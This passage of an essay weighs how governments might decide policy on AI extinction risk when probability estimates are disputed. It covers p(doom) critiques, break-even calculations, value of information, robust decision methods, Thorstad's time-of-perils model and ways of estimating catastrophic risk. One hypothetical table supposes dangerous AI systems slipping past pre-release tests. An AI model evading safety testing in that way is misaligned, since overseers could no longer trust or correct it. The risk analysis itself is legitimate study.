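Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among those who work on safety, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly permanent. The survey is good evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote themselves, which Narayanan and Kapoor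 also reject in their autumn 2026 essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* But the survey doesn't rule out the selection effect they describe, because academics chose their field too.

Hickman proposes judging forecasters by their record on nearer-term questions about AI. She argues that people should put less trust in someone who dismisses AI as hype if the pace of progress keeps surprising him. She also shows how much a number can add to ordinary commentary. In December 2021 Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. In the same weeks *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

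Anyone could see the danger rising by following the numbers, but it was hard to see from the articles. However, those forecasters had fresh news and learned the outcome within eleven weeks. Someone could predict the pace of AI progress very well and still have no idea whether people will keep control of the AI systems they build.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument against unreliable estimates at governments, because governments can compel people. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, since readers can ignore them. But a minister who restricts open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, has to give a reason to the people who wanted to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs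 that reasonable people can reject". A minister whose reason is an expert's 10% estimate can't explain that reason if the expert can't explain the estimate.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor offered some evidence that people object on these grounds. They report that many of the scholars who opposed a proposed AI safety law in California thought the state was exceeding its authority on the basis of an unconvincing justification. This is their impression of a debate in which they had their own view, so it doesn't prove much.

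The principle also covers less than it first appears to. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between requiring licences for AI models, which restricts people, and spending more on defences, which doesn't. So their argument doesn't apply to most of Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, because most of that money would pay for things like vaccines and protective equipment. Even a restriction doesn't have to be based on a probability. If engineers had repeatedly failed to control a system in tests, a government could ban it and tell the public why.

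The principle also does little to protect the many people who have no wish to build or use advanced AI. They might reasonably reject being put at risk because a developer believes its system is safe, and that belief is controversial too. Avoiding controversial beliefs therefore does not help a minister decide whether to disappoint them or the developer.

### From fear to number and back

Narayanan and Kapoor think most people who quote an estimate of extinction risk just want to show that experts are worried. They doubt that numbers help even with that. Lina Khan bewildered experts when, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. A 15% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist at about a thousandth of her figure, roughly 1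 in 7,000.

They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather "cut the charade of quantification". Although they disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, they praise its bluntness. The statement called for the world to make extinction risk from AI a priority and gave no probability.

Senator Bernie Sanders's call for action on AI in late 2026 is a more recent case that fits their description. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he cited Hinton. The article gives Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, but in the remarks it quotes, Sanders says only that leading scientists are "concerned". He could have made the same appeal if Hinton had said 5% or 40%.

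Khan's remark is weaker evidence than it looks. The 15% was her own estimate, so nobody else's number misled her. And if she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have learned how much danger she thought an optimist could accept. Hickman defends numbers for this reason. In her example, you put the risk from AI at one in a million and she puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack carried out with AI shuts down the US power grid for a day, and you move to one in a thousand while she moves to 10.2%. The difference between these updates shows that she had expected something like this (she gave it an 80% chance) and you had not (you gave it 1%).

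The figures in this example contradict each other. A 1% chance of an event that would raise your estimate to one in a thousand contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to your estimate today, so the total can't be one in a million. This mistake, by someone who works on forecasting for a living, supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that very small probabilities are hard to handle. It also supports Hickman, because nobody could have found the mistake if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely".

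Harford worries more about what a number leaves out. He retells scenario-planning expert Kees van der Heijden's story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they had not thought seriously about whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly calls for people to examine the routes to AI catastrophe and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims. Ord's estimate of 10% can start that sort of discussion because he published the two judgements behind it, but Hubinger's post included nothing comparable to examine.

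### Why vast stakes make a doubtful number dangerous

A rough estimate does limited damage when the stakes are modest. A shopkeeper who overestimates the chance of burglary tenfold buys a lock she didn't need. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when billions of lives are at stake, the same kind of error can justify almost anything. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify huge spending or even a halt to AI development. At 0.01%, the figure is 800,000. A policymaker may regard both probabilities as low, but the expected deaths differ by a factor of 100.

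*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) gives the example of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who announced just after winning a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. As Gowers describes his view, if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million lives in expectation. That is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a thousandth of an existing 10% risk, the expected number is about 800,000. If mathematicians lower the probability by one in a billion, it is about eight. As with Shulman and Thornley's package, the expected number of lives saved depends on a reduction that nobody can measure.

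Pascal's mugging is a story about where such reasoning can lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses because the man will probably never return. The mugger argues that if there is even one chance in 1,000 that he is honest, Pascal should accept a promise to repay 2,000 times the money. If the wallet holds $100, that promise has an expected value of $200. Pascal answers that such a large repayment is even less likely, so the mugger offers more. He eventually promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

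The mugger wins because he can always raise the reward after Pascal has named a probability. Pascal could protect himself by insisting that the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises. But then he needs to judge whether a promise has one chance in a trillion or one in a quadrillion of being kept, and no evidence helps anyone do that. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in the argument that extinction is unimaginably bad because it prevents all future lives. If the loss is large enough, preventing extinction comes first however small the risk.

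Price fairly replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and Yudkowsky himself thinks the risk is very high. This answers the objection to tiny probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to unsupported ones, and someone can claim a higher probability without having more evidence for it. They imagined an alien landing with a probability of 80%, and nobody would have found that figure more believable than one in a trillion.

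There are surely some better grounds for the AI estimates than for the mugger's promise, since many researchers who study AI share the concern and can explain why, while the mugger is a stranger trying to get someone's wallet. These grounds justify taking the danger seriously, but a minister can't use them to decide whether to put 10% or 0.1% in her calculation.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value reasoning in principle, and their essay on the AI safety movement praises it for showing how badly governments have prepared for pandemics. They cite a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, published before Covid-19, which warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Pandemics of that size have happened before, but one engineered to kill everyone would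 be unprecedented. By their own test, then, an estimate like Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics ought to be as suspect as his 1 in 10 for AI.

### The forecasts they accept

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is narrower than their title might suggest. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of the practice. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, but they want them to explain clearly how they reached each forecast. They write in the 2026 introduction that forecasters don't intend to mislead anyone and that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make forecasts about AI.

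Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs or its scores on particular tests, because people can check them and learn which forecasters to trust. They want even these milestones to be carefully defined. In 2024, over 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this test was far too weak to guide policy.

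Tetlock is trying to connect milestones like these to catastrophe. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI systems to forecast AI disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters might happen soon enough to test the forecasts. The project currently puts the chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. In the same month, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. A few years of results on smaller disasters might give some reason to prefer one figure to the other, if skill at forecasting a thousand deaths carries over to forecasting billions.

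Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that existential risk forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. A company doesn't have to justify its choices to voters, but a baseless forecast is no more accurate when a company uses it than when a government does. An AI company's decision to release a dangerous system would also affect the rest of the world.

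### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons forecasters might exaggerate the risk from AI, but set aside the reasons they might understate it. They explain in a footnote that the burden of proof is on people who use high estimates to call for restrictions on freedom. Price, by contrast, places the burden on those who want to dismiss the risk.

Hickman, a reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asked whether the uncertainty also applies to their own claims. They hold that nobody can estimate the risk, but also that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase it. Hickman asked how much restriction would increase the risk. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they expect an increase. They argued that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power, create single points of failure and leave everyone else with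 weaker defences. These arguments are sensible, but they are also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, made without a reference class or a trusted theory.

Uncertainty alone can't justify waiting either. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, accepts that uncertainty makes it tempting to postpone action but adds that "delay carries its own risks". The Institute for Law & AI publishes a similar argument that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee advanced AI, so they have to start before it arrives. Uncertainty is also a problem for people who want to halt AI development, because they can't say how much humanity would lose by going without it.

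Low estimates can also mislead. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 2% with strong regulation and 20% without it, and thinks there is a 75% chance of strong regulation. Her overall estimate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20%, or 6.5%. If a minister finds 6.5% tolerable and decides not to regulate, the forecaster's estimate of the risk rises to 20%.

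Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that estimating the risk as if there were no safety measures could avoid this problem. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that works.

The claim about the burden of proof is persuasive as a rule about coercion, because a government that stops people from publishing their work owes them a better reason than "an expert said 10%". The claim is much less persuasive as a way of judging the danger, since who has to justify a policy has no bearing on what an AI system will do. Even if a minister accepts that the high estimates are baseless, they can't assume that the risk is low.

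In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor offered a more careful version of their argument in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They proposed that an intervention needs more justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who would not directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. By these criteria, a voluntary agreement to test models before release needs little justification, while an emergency order against open models would need a great deal.

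The scale leaves out how easily each mistake could be reversed. Narayanan and Kapoor recount how the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually undid those restrictions. Governments don't always give powers back, and Narayanan and Kapoor also note that dynamite bombings helped expand the FBI's surveillance. Still, a later government can repeal a needless restriction on AI, while extinction is permanent, so there is reason to accept some needless restrictions if the danger is more credible than the mugger's promise.

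Instead of restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI were negligible. The reader who had asked about uncertainty accepted this criterion but also wanted the policies to do good if the risk were high.

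## Decisions that do not turn on the exact probability

Some decisions need no rigorous estimate of the risk. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) gives the example of switching off the light when you leave a room. This very slightly reduces the risk from global warming and saves money, and the only drawback is the effort of flipping the switch. It is therefore worth doing whether warming has one chance in ten of destroying civilisation or one in a billion.

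Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good even if AI posed no danger. A government can justify these more easily than other policies without knowing the exact probability of catastrophe, but most still use money and officials' time that could go elsewhere. Baum accepts that governments need quantitative analysis to decide how much attention catastrophic risks deserve. He thinks they also often need it when an action reduces one danger and increases another.

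Nuclear disarmament is one of his examples. Nuclear weapons may deter major wars, but they make any war that does happen far deadlier. Suppose they would make a major war ten times as deadly. Disarmament would then reduce expected deaths unless it made a major war at least ten times as likely. A government could apply this test without knowing whether the chance of a major war is 1% or 5%, but it would still have to make the difficult judgment of whether deterrence prevents at least nine in ten major wars.

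Nuclear power is more complicated because it affects two hazards. It can replace fossil fuels, which reduces the risk from global warming, but it can also help countries acquire nuclear weapons, which is why Iran's nuclear programme worries other governments. To compare these effects, a government needs some idea of how likely each hazard is to cause a catastrophe. It also has to consider cleaner air, the chance of a meltdown and the feelings of people who dislike nuclear power. Restricting advanced AI involves a similar trade-off. It might stop people losing control of AI systems, but it would also delay the benefits of those systems, which could include help in preventing other catastrophes.

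Baum developed the argument in a 2020 reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox's review of methods. His summary, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, says quantification is arguably important "only when it affects actual decisions". In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox broadly agreed and added that which kinds of claim are appropriate depends on the context in which someone quantifies a risk. For example, a rough figure might be good enough to choose a topic for a research grant, but not to set a national budget.

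Many powerful people don't use such figures. Baum observes that the leaders of nuclear-armed states tend not to think in terms of risk analysis, and that most agencies that manage risks deal with smaller and likelier ones. He and his colleagues therefore also look for measures that these people would want for other reasons. They call this mainstreaming, a term from natural hazards specialists, who try to build disaster protection into ordinary economic development plans.

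Baum has also found that decision-makers often care less about the number than about the analysis behind it. His institute's model of nuclear war separates wars that leaders start deliberately from wars they start because they mistake something else for an attack. In 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency texted the public a false warning of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. Baum sees no sign that anyone with the authority to launch nuclear weapons came close to acting on it. But a government can use such an incident to improve its own warning system without knowing the annual probability of nuclear war.

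In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) analyse AI in this way and decline to estimate a probability of extinction. They trace the steps by which a failure might spread, defeat attempts to stop it and leave humanity unable to recover, and ask what could block each step. Blocking an essential step makes that route to catastrophe less likely, although they warn that other routes may stay open. A regulator could use their analysis to find a missing safeguard, but not to decide whether the safeguard was worth $33 billion.

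### The break-even probability

A minister who has a price for a programme can start by asking how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the programme to pay for itself. Call the probability of catastrophe *p*, the loss if it happens *L*, and the fraction of the risk that the programme removes *f*. Without the programme the expected loss is *pL*. The programme removes a fraction *f* of that, so its expected benefit is *pfL*. If it costs *C*, the benefit equals the cost when

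*p* = *C* / (*f* × *L*).

This is the break-even probability. The programme is worth funding only if the true probability is higher.

If each life is valued at $10 million, a catastrophe that killed all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3,300 trillion. A programme that removes 1% of the risk breaks even when its cost equals $33 trillion times the probability of the catastrophe. The break-even probability is therefore 0.1% for a programme that costs $33 billion and 1% for one that costs $330 billion.

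*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists two estimates from a forecasting tournament of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, gave 0.38%, and experts on the subject gave 3%.

| | Programme costing $33 billion | Programme costing $330 billion |
|---|---|---|
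| Break-even probability | 0.1% | 1% |
| Benefit minus cost at 0.38% | $92 billion | −$205 billion |
| Benefit minus cost at 3% | $957 billion | $660 billion |

The cheaper programme is worth funding on either estimate, so a minister can fund it without deciding which one to believe. At $330 billion she has to choose between them, because the programme is worth funding on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. Shulman and Thornley were referring to thresholds like this when they wrote that their estimates "need not be perfectly accurate", since it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value.

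The agreement on the cheaper programme depends on when the catastrophe would happen, which the example ignores. The same post discounts future benefits at 3% a year. At that rate, a loss fifty years from now counts for less than a quarter as much as a loss today, so the cheaper programme's break-even probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.44%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low to justify it. The agreement also depends on how long the programme's protection lasts. For extinction by 2050, the superforecasters gave only 0.03% and the experts 1.1%, so the two groups would disagree even about the cheaper programme if it offered protection only until then.

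The example also counts only American deaths. If the minister valued all 8 billion people equally, the break-even probabilities would fall to about 0.004% and 0.04%, and either estimate would justify both programmes. Counting everyone divides the thresholds by 24, while the estimates differ by a factor of eight, so the minister's choice of whose lives to count can matter more than her choice of forecasters.

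The 1% reduction is an assumption too. If the cheaper programme removed only a tenth as much risk, its break-even probability would rise from 0.1% to 1%. People who think the risk is high because AI systems are hard to control may also expect any programme to remove less of it, which would narrow the practical difference between them and the sceptics.

The price per life is doubtful as well, because it is based on small risks. Multiplying it by a whole population gives a sum about a hundred times what the United States produces in a year. For this reason, Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids pricing lives and instead compares how much different measures reduce the probability of catastrophe per dollar. He notes that published values for preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. His method can rank the measures, but it can't show whether even the best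 of them is worth its cost.

A government that judges each programme as if the other dangers didn't exist can also make the wrong choice, even if every probability it uses is correct. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that each possible catastrophe is a background risk that affects how much it is worth paying to avoid the others.

### What a better estimate is worth

According to Baum's summary, methods that give better estimates are also harder to use, so a minister needs to know when a better estimate is worth the effort. In standard decision theory, information has value only if it could change the decision.

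Suppose she gives equal chances to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, so that her own probability is 1.69%. For the $33 billion programme, she should pay nothing to find out which group is right, because she would fund it either way. At 1.69%, the $330 billion programme has an expected benefit of about $558 billion, so without further information she should fund it too. But if she learned that the superforecasters were right, she would cancel it and avoid a net loss of $205 billion. She gives that a 50% chance, so the information is worth up to about $102 billion.

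Any real study could be wrong. If a study identified the right group 80% of the time and its result favoured the superforecasters, her probability would fall to about 0.9%, just below the threshold, and she would cancel the programme. A study that accurate would be worth about $16 billion. If it were right only 75% of the time, the same result would leave her at 1.035%. She would still fund the programme, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision, even though it would change her estimate substantially.

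Barrett gives a more realistic illustration, though he describes his model as very simple. He compares spending $7.5 billion to track and deflect asteroids for thirty years with spending $1.8 trillion to store a year's food for 7 billion people. The food would help people survive failed harvests after an asteroid impact, a comet impact or a nuclear war. If he leaves out nuclear war, asteroid tracking reduces the probability of catastrophe about twenty times as much per dollar as the food does, and it has a 99.9% chance of being the better buy in the model. If he includes nuclear war, the food does about two and a half times as well as the tracking on average, but it has only an 80% chance of being the better buy.

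He calculates that perfect information would be worth $400 million in the first case and $2 billion in the second. His formula differs from the standard one because it can assign value to research even when the best measure stays the same. Still, the information is worth more where the choice is less certain. The example also shows that leaving out a hazard can reverse a ranking, which more precision about asteroids would not reveal.

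In *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, Newberry defines the benefit of searching for asteroids as the expected value of learning the results. A telescope can't deflect an asteroid, so the search is worthwhile only if someone would act differently after finding one on course for the Earth.

### Choosing without probabilities

Some researchers prefer not to calculate expected values for these decisions. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp criticise the field's use of expected value under uncertainty as one of several methods that are "hard to justify". With the main alternatives, decision-makers look for a policy that does reasonably well across many possible futures, instead of the one that does best on average.

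Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed one of these methods, robust decision-making, and have used it to plan water supplies. They begin with candidate plans and use a computer to test each one in many possible futures. They look for the conditions under which a plan fails, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. They wait until the end to ask whether the remaining failures are plausible enough to worry about.

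Robust satisficing is a rule for making the final choice. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing an option that is good enough. A robust satisficer sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the policy that achieves it across the widest range of futures. Suppose a minister is choosing among three policies on AI and considers three futures, with these results:

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous and tests reveal it | AI is dangerous and tests miss it |
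|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Tests before release | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| A ban | Unacceptable, because people lose the benefits | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Having no rules does worst, and testing and a ban tie because each is acceptable in two futures out of three. But the minister could break the tie by dividing the futures differently, even though nothing about AI had changed. If she split "AI is safe" into one future where progress is fast and another where it is slow, testing would be acceptable in three futures out of four and a ban in only two. If she instead split the last future according to how the system evades the tests, a ban would be acceptable in three and testing in two.

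The main objection to robust methods is that they still rely on implicit probabilities. Counting futures treats them as equally likely, so deciding how to divide them in effect assigns probabilities. Deciding which futures to include also involves a judgment about probability. For example, a minister could include a future in which testing itself provokes a disaster. If she leaves it out, she presumably thinks it too unlikely to matter.

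The objection is correct that these methods still depend on probability, but they can make it easier to use. An analyst who finds that testing fails only when dangerous systems pass the tests gives the minister a specific question to investigate. The minister may then need to judge only whether such failures are likely enough to justify a ban, which is another break-even calculation. And if a policy is acceptable in all the futures that anyone takes seriously, she doesn't need to count them.

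A decision can also stay the same under different definitions of catastrophe. Barrett recommends checking whether the choice changes when the threshold moves, say from extinction to the collapse of civilisation. This is often easy to check. For example, a programme that is worth its cost because it prevents extinction is even more worthwhile if it also prevents lesser disasters.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) calculates the benefit of halving all human-made catastrophic risk at many different levels of risk. It finds substantial benefits across the range it treats as plausible, which is evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on one disputed estimate. The conclusion does depend on the main calculation's assumptions that future lives count as much as present ones, over a very long period, and that people can halve the risk.

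### When a higher risk adds nothing to the value of protection

In the cases discussed so far, a higher probability of catastrophe has always made protection more valuable. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad shows that this can fail for someone who cares about all future generations. He builds on a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, that every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, *r*, and that any catastrophe means extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

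If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century means an average of five centuries of human existence, this one and four more. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so the expected gain is a tenth of five centuries, or half a century. If the risk is 2% per century, survival means an average of fifty centuries. Halving this century's risk then raises the chance of survival by only 1 percentage point, but the expected gain is still half a century.

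In general, surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so its value is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

In this model, the benefit does not depend on the level of risk, because a higher risk also shortens the future, which reduces the loss by exactly enough to offset the higher probability. In the minister's break-even calculation, the loss *L* was fixed, so the benefit rose with the probability.

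This result comes from assuming that risk is constant. Someone who accepts that assumption and puts this century's risk at 20% must also expect 20% in every later century, so saving humanity now usually gains only a few centuries. A minister who counts only people already alive can ignore the result, because the number of lives she wants to save doesn't depend on what happens in the year 3000.

A higher risk estimate weakens the case for protection in two other versions of the model. If protection cuts the risk by one percentage point, rather than by a fraction, it is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%. Thorstad also considers a version in which value grows steadily from century to century, with the tenth worth ten times the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half of the present century's value if the risk is 20%, and five times that value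 if the risk is 2%.

The case recovers if the danger is temporary. Many people who think the risk is high also think that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will drop sharply. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk during the perils is 20% per century:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
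|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Whether a higher estimate of present risk strengthens or weakens the case for protection depends on how long the perils last. Suppose the risk falls to 0.01% per century once they end. By Thorstad's formula, if the perils last only for this century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth ten times as much when that risk is 20% as when it is 2%. If they last twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only about a fifth as much at 20% as at 2%, because at 20% per century humanity will probably not survive long enough to reach safety anyway.

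Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. He argues that people who worry about new technology should expect future technology to be even more dangerous. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 this century. Thorstad thinks the best argument for a safer future comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, in whose economic model societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people concerned about existential risk blame technology, and it assumes that societies spend their money optimally. In his later paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk may still be valuable, but perhaps not astronomically so.

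He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the other risks. This may be the most important case for people who worry mainly about AI. A funder who expects AI either to destroy humanity this century or to make it safe for a very long time should treat Ord's 1 in 10 as ten times as strong a reason to act as 1 in 100.

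## How reliable calculated estimates are

A minister who has worked out a break-even probability still needs to know whether the real risk is above or below it. She can ask people for their opinions or ask researchers to calculate a figure from data or a model. Calculated figures can differ widely, even though calculation looks more objective. Two experts used the same model and much of the same data to estimate the risk from a flu experiment, and their answers differed by a factor of about 40 million.

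### Where the published figures come from

Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard and sorted them by method. About 45% of their sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. They rated each method on four criteria: rigour (how well it uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles doubt about the answer), accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how much its results help people choose policies).

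| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely logical arguments | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | Low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Averages of many opinions | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
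| Weighted averages of opinions | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert panels | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
| Large scientific models, adapted | High | High | High | Very low |

Baum concludes from these ratings that better methods are harder to use, and the table supports him. If "very low" counts as 0 and "high" as 3, the three most accessible methods average about 1.8 points out of 9 on the other criteria. Those with medium accessibility average 4.3, those with low accessibility average 5.8, and adapted scientific models score the full 9. Weighted averages of opinions are the only method that is both hard to produce and poor on the other criteria, and nobody in the survey had used them for existential risk.

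However, these ratings are the survey authors' informal judgements, and nobody can check them against results. Baum's finding is therefore evidence of what a few specialists think of the methods, not of how accurate the methods are. Any such list is also likely to show some trade-off between ease and quality, because researchers tend to drop methods that are both difficult and bad.

The logical arguments are easy to apply but provide little information. Richard Gott assumed that we are equally likely to be living at any point in human history. On that assumption, there is a 2.5% chance that we are in the last 2.5% of it, which would give our 200,000-year-old species at most about 5,100 more years. Spread evenly over those years, the 2.5% is a risk of about 0.05% per century. Another version of the argument gives a 20% chance that humanity won't survive the next century, which is 400 times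 higher. Neither version uses any evidence about wars, diseases or machines.

### Extrapolations, chains and networks

Researchers can estimate the chance of a large disaster by extending the pattern found in records of smaller ones. The blogger titotal tries this in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, using a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years. The attacks roughly follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years.

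titotal advises readers not to take this seriously. The trend holds across three powers of ten, and the calculation extends it across seven more. The slope also changed during the period, with an exponent that varied from 1.5 to 3. If you start from the same point and extend both slopes across seven powers of ten, the results differ by a factor of about 30 billion (10 to the power of 1.5 × 7). The method also assumes that future terrorists will have much the same weapons as past ones.

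A short record can also lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that a risk is negligible. If a disaster has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records won't contain one. Gordon Woo, who models disasters, recommends studying near misses as well, since they reveal dangers that haven't yet done any harm.

When a catastrophe has no precedent, researchers can split it into steps that have precedents. They multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war this way, multiplying four probabilities for a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Beard and colleagues note that he was open about selecting his evidence to avoid looking "alarmist".

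The usual mistake in multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps is to treat the steps as independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of getting through each, which comes to 1.6%. But the support that got Trump through the early stages also helped him in the later ones, and he won the nomination.

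Errors in the individual steps also combine. If each of six estimates is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, some will cancel and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 15. If all six are too high, or all six too low, the product will be wrong by a factor of 729. Errors can easily all fall in the same direction when one person with a firm opinion chooses all the inputs.

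A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through everything that could cause it. The analyst multiplies probabilities where several things must all go wrong, and adds them (a good approximation for small numbers) where any one is enough. Suppose a virus can escape from a laboratory in two ways. A worker might catch it, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, and nobody notice, with a chance of 1 in 10. Or someone might send out a live sample in the belief that it is dead, with a chance of 1 in 2,000. Unnoticed infections then contribute 1 in 10,000 and mistaken samples 5 in 10,000, for a total of 6 in 10,000. (These figures are invented.)

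The total is too low if the analyst has forgotten a route. It can also be too low because a fault tree normally treats failures as independent. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if the laboratory is short of staff one day in twenty, and each safeguard fails 10% of the time on those days, both fail together about 5 times in 10,000, even if each still fails only 1% of the time overall.

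A Bayesian network can represent this, because the analyst states how likely each failure is under each combination of causes. But it needs many inputs. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and when data are scarce the analyst has to guess many of them. Beard and colleagues found no one who had applied such a network directly to existential risk.

They gave their best ratings to models that scientists have already built for other purposes, such as climate models, but few existential risk researchers have the skill to adapt one. Most of these models were also designed for less extreme conditions, so if one predicts a catastrophe, experts may disagree about whether the danger is real or the model has failed.

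### The laboratory-flu dispute

In 2012 two groups reported that they had adapted bird flu to spread between mammals. Some scientists thought such work too dangerous to do, while others thought it essential for preparing for pandemics, according to *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, a 2023 editorial. One of the groups, led by the virologist Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, made a virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu.

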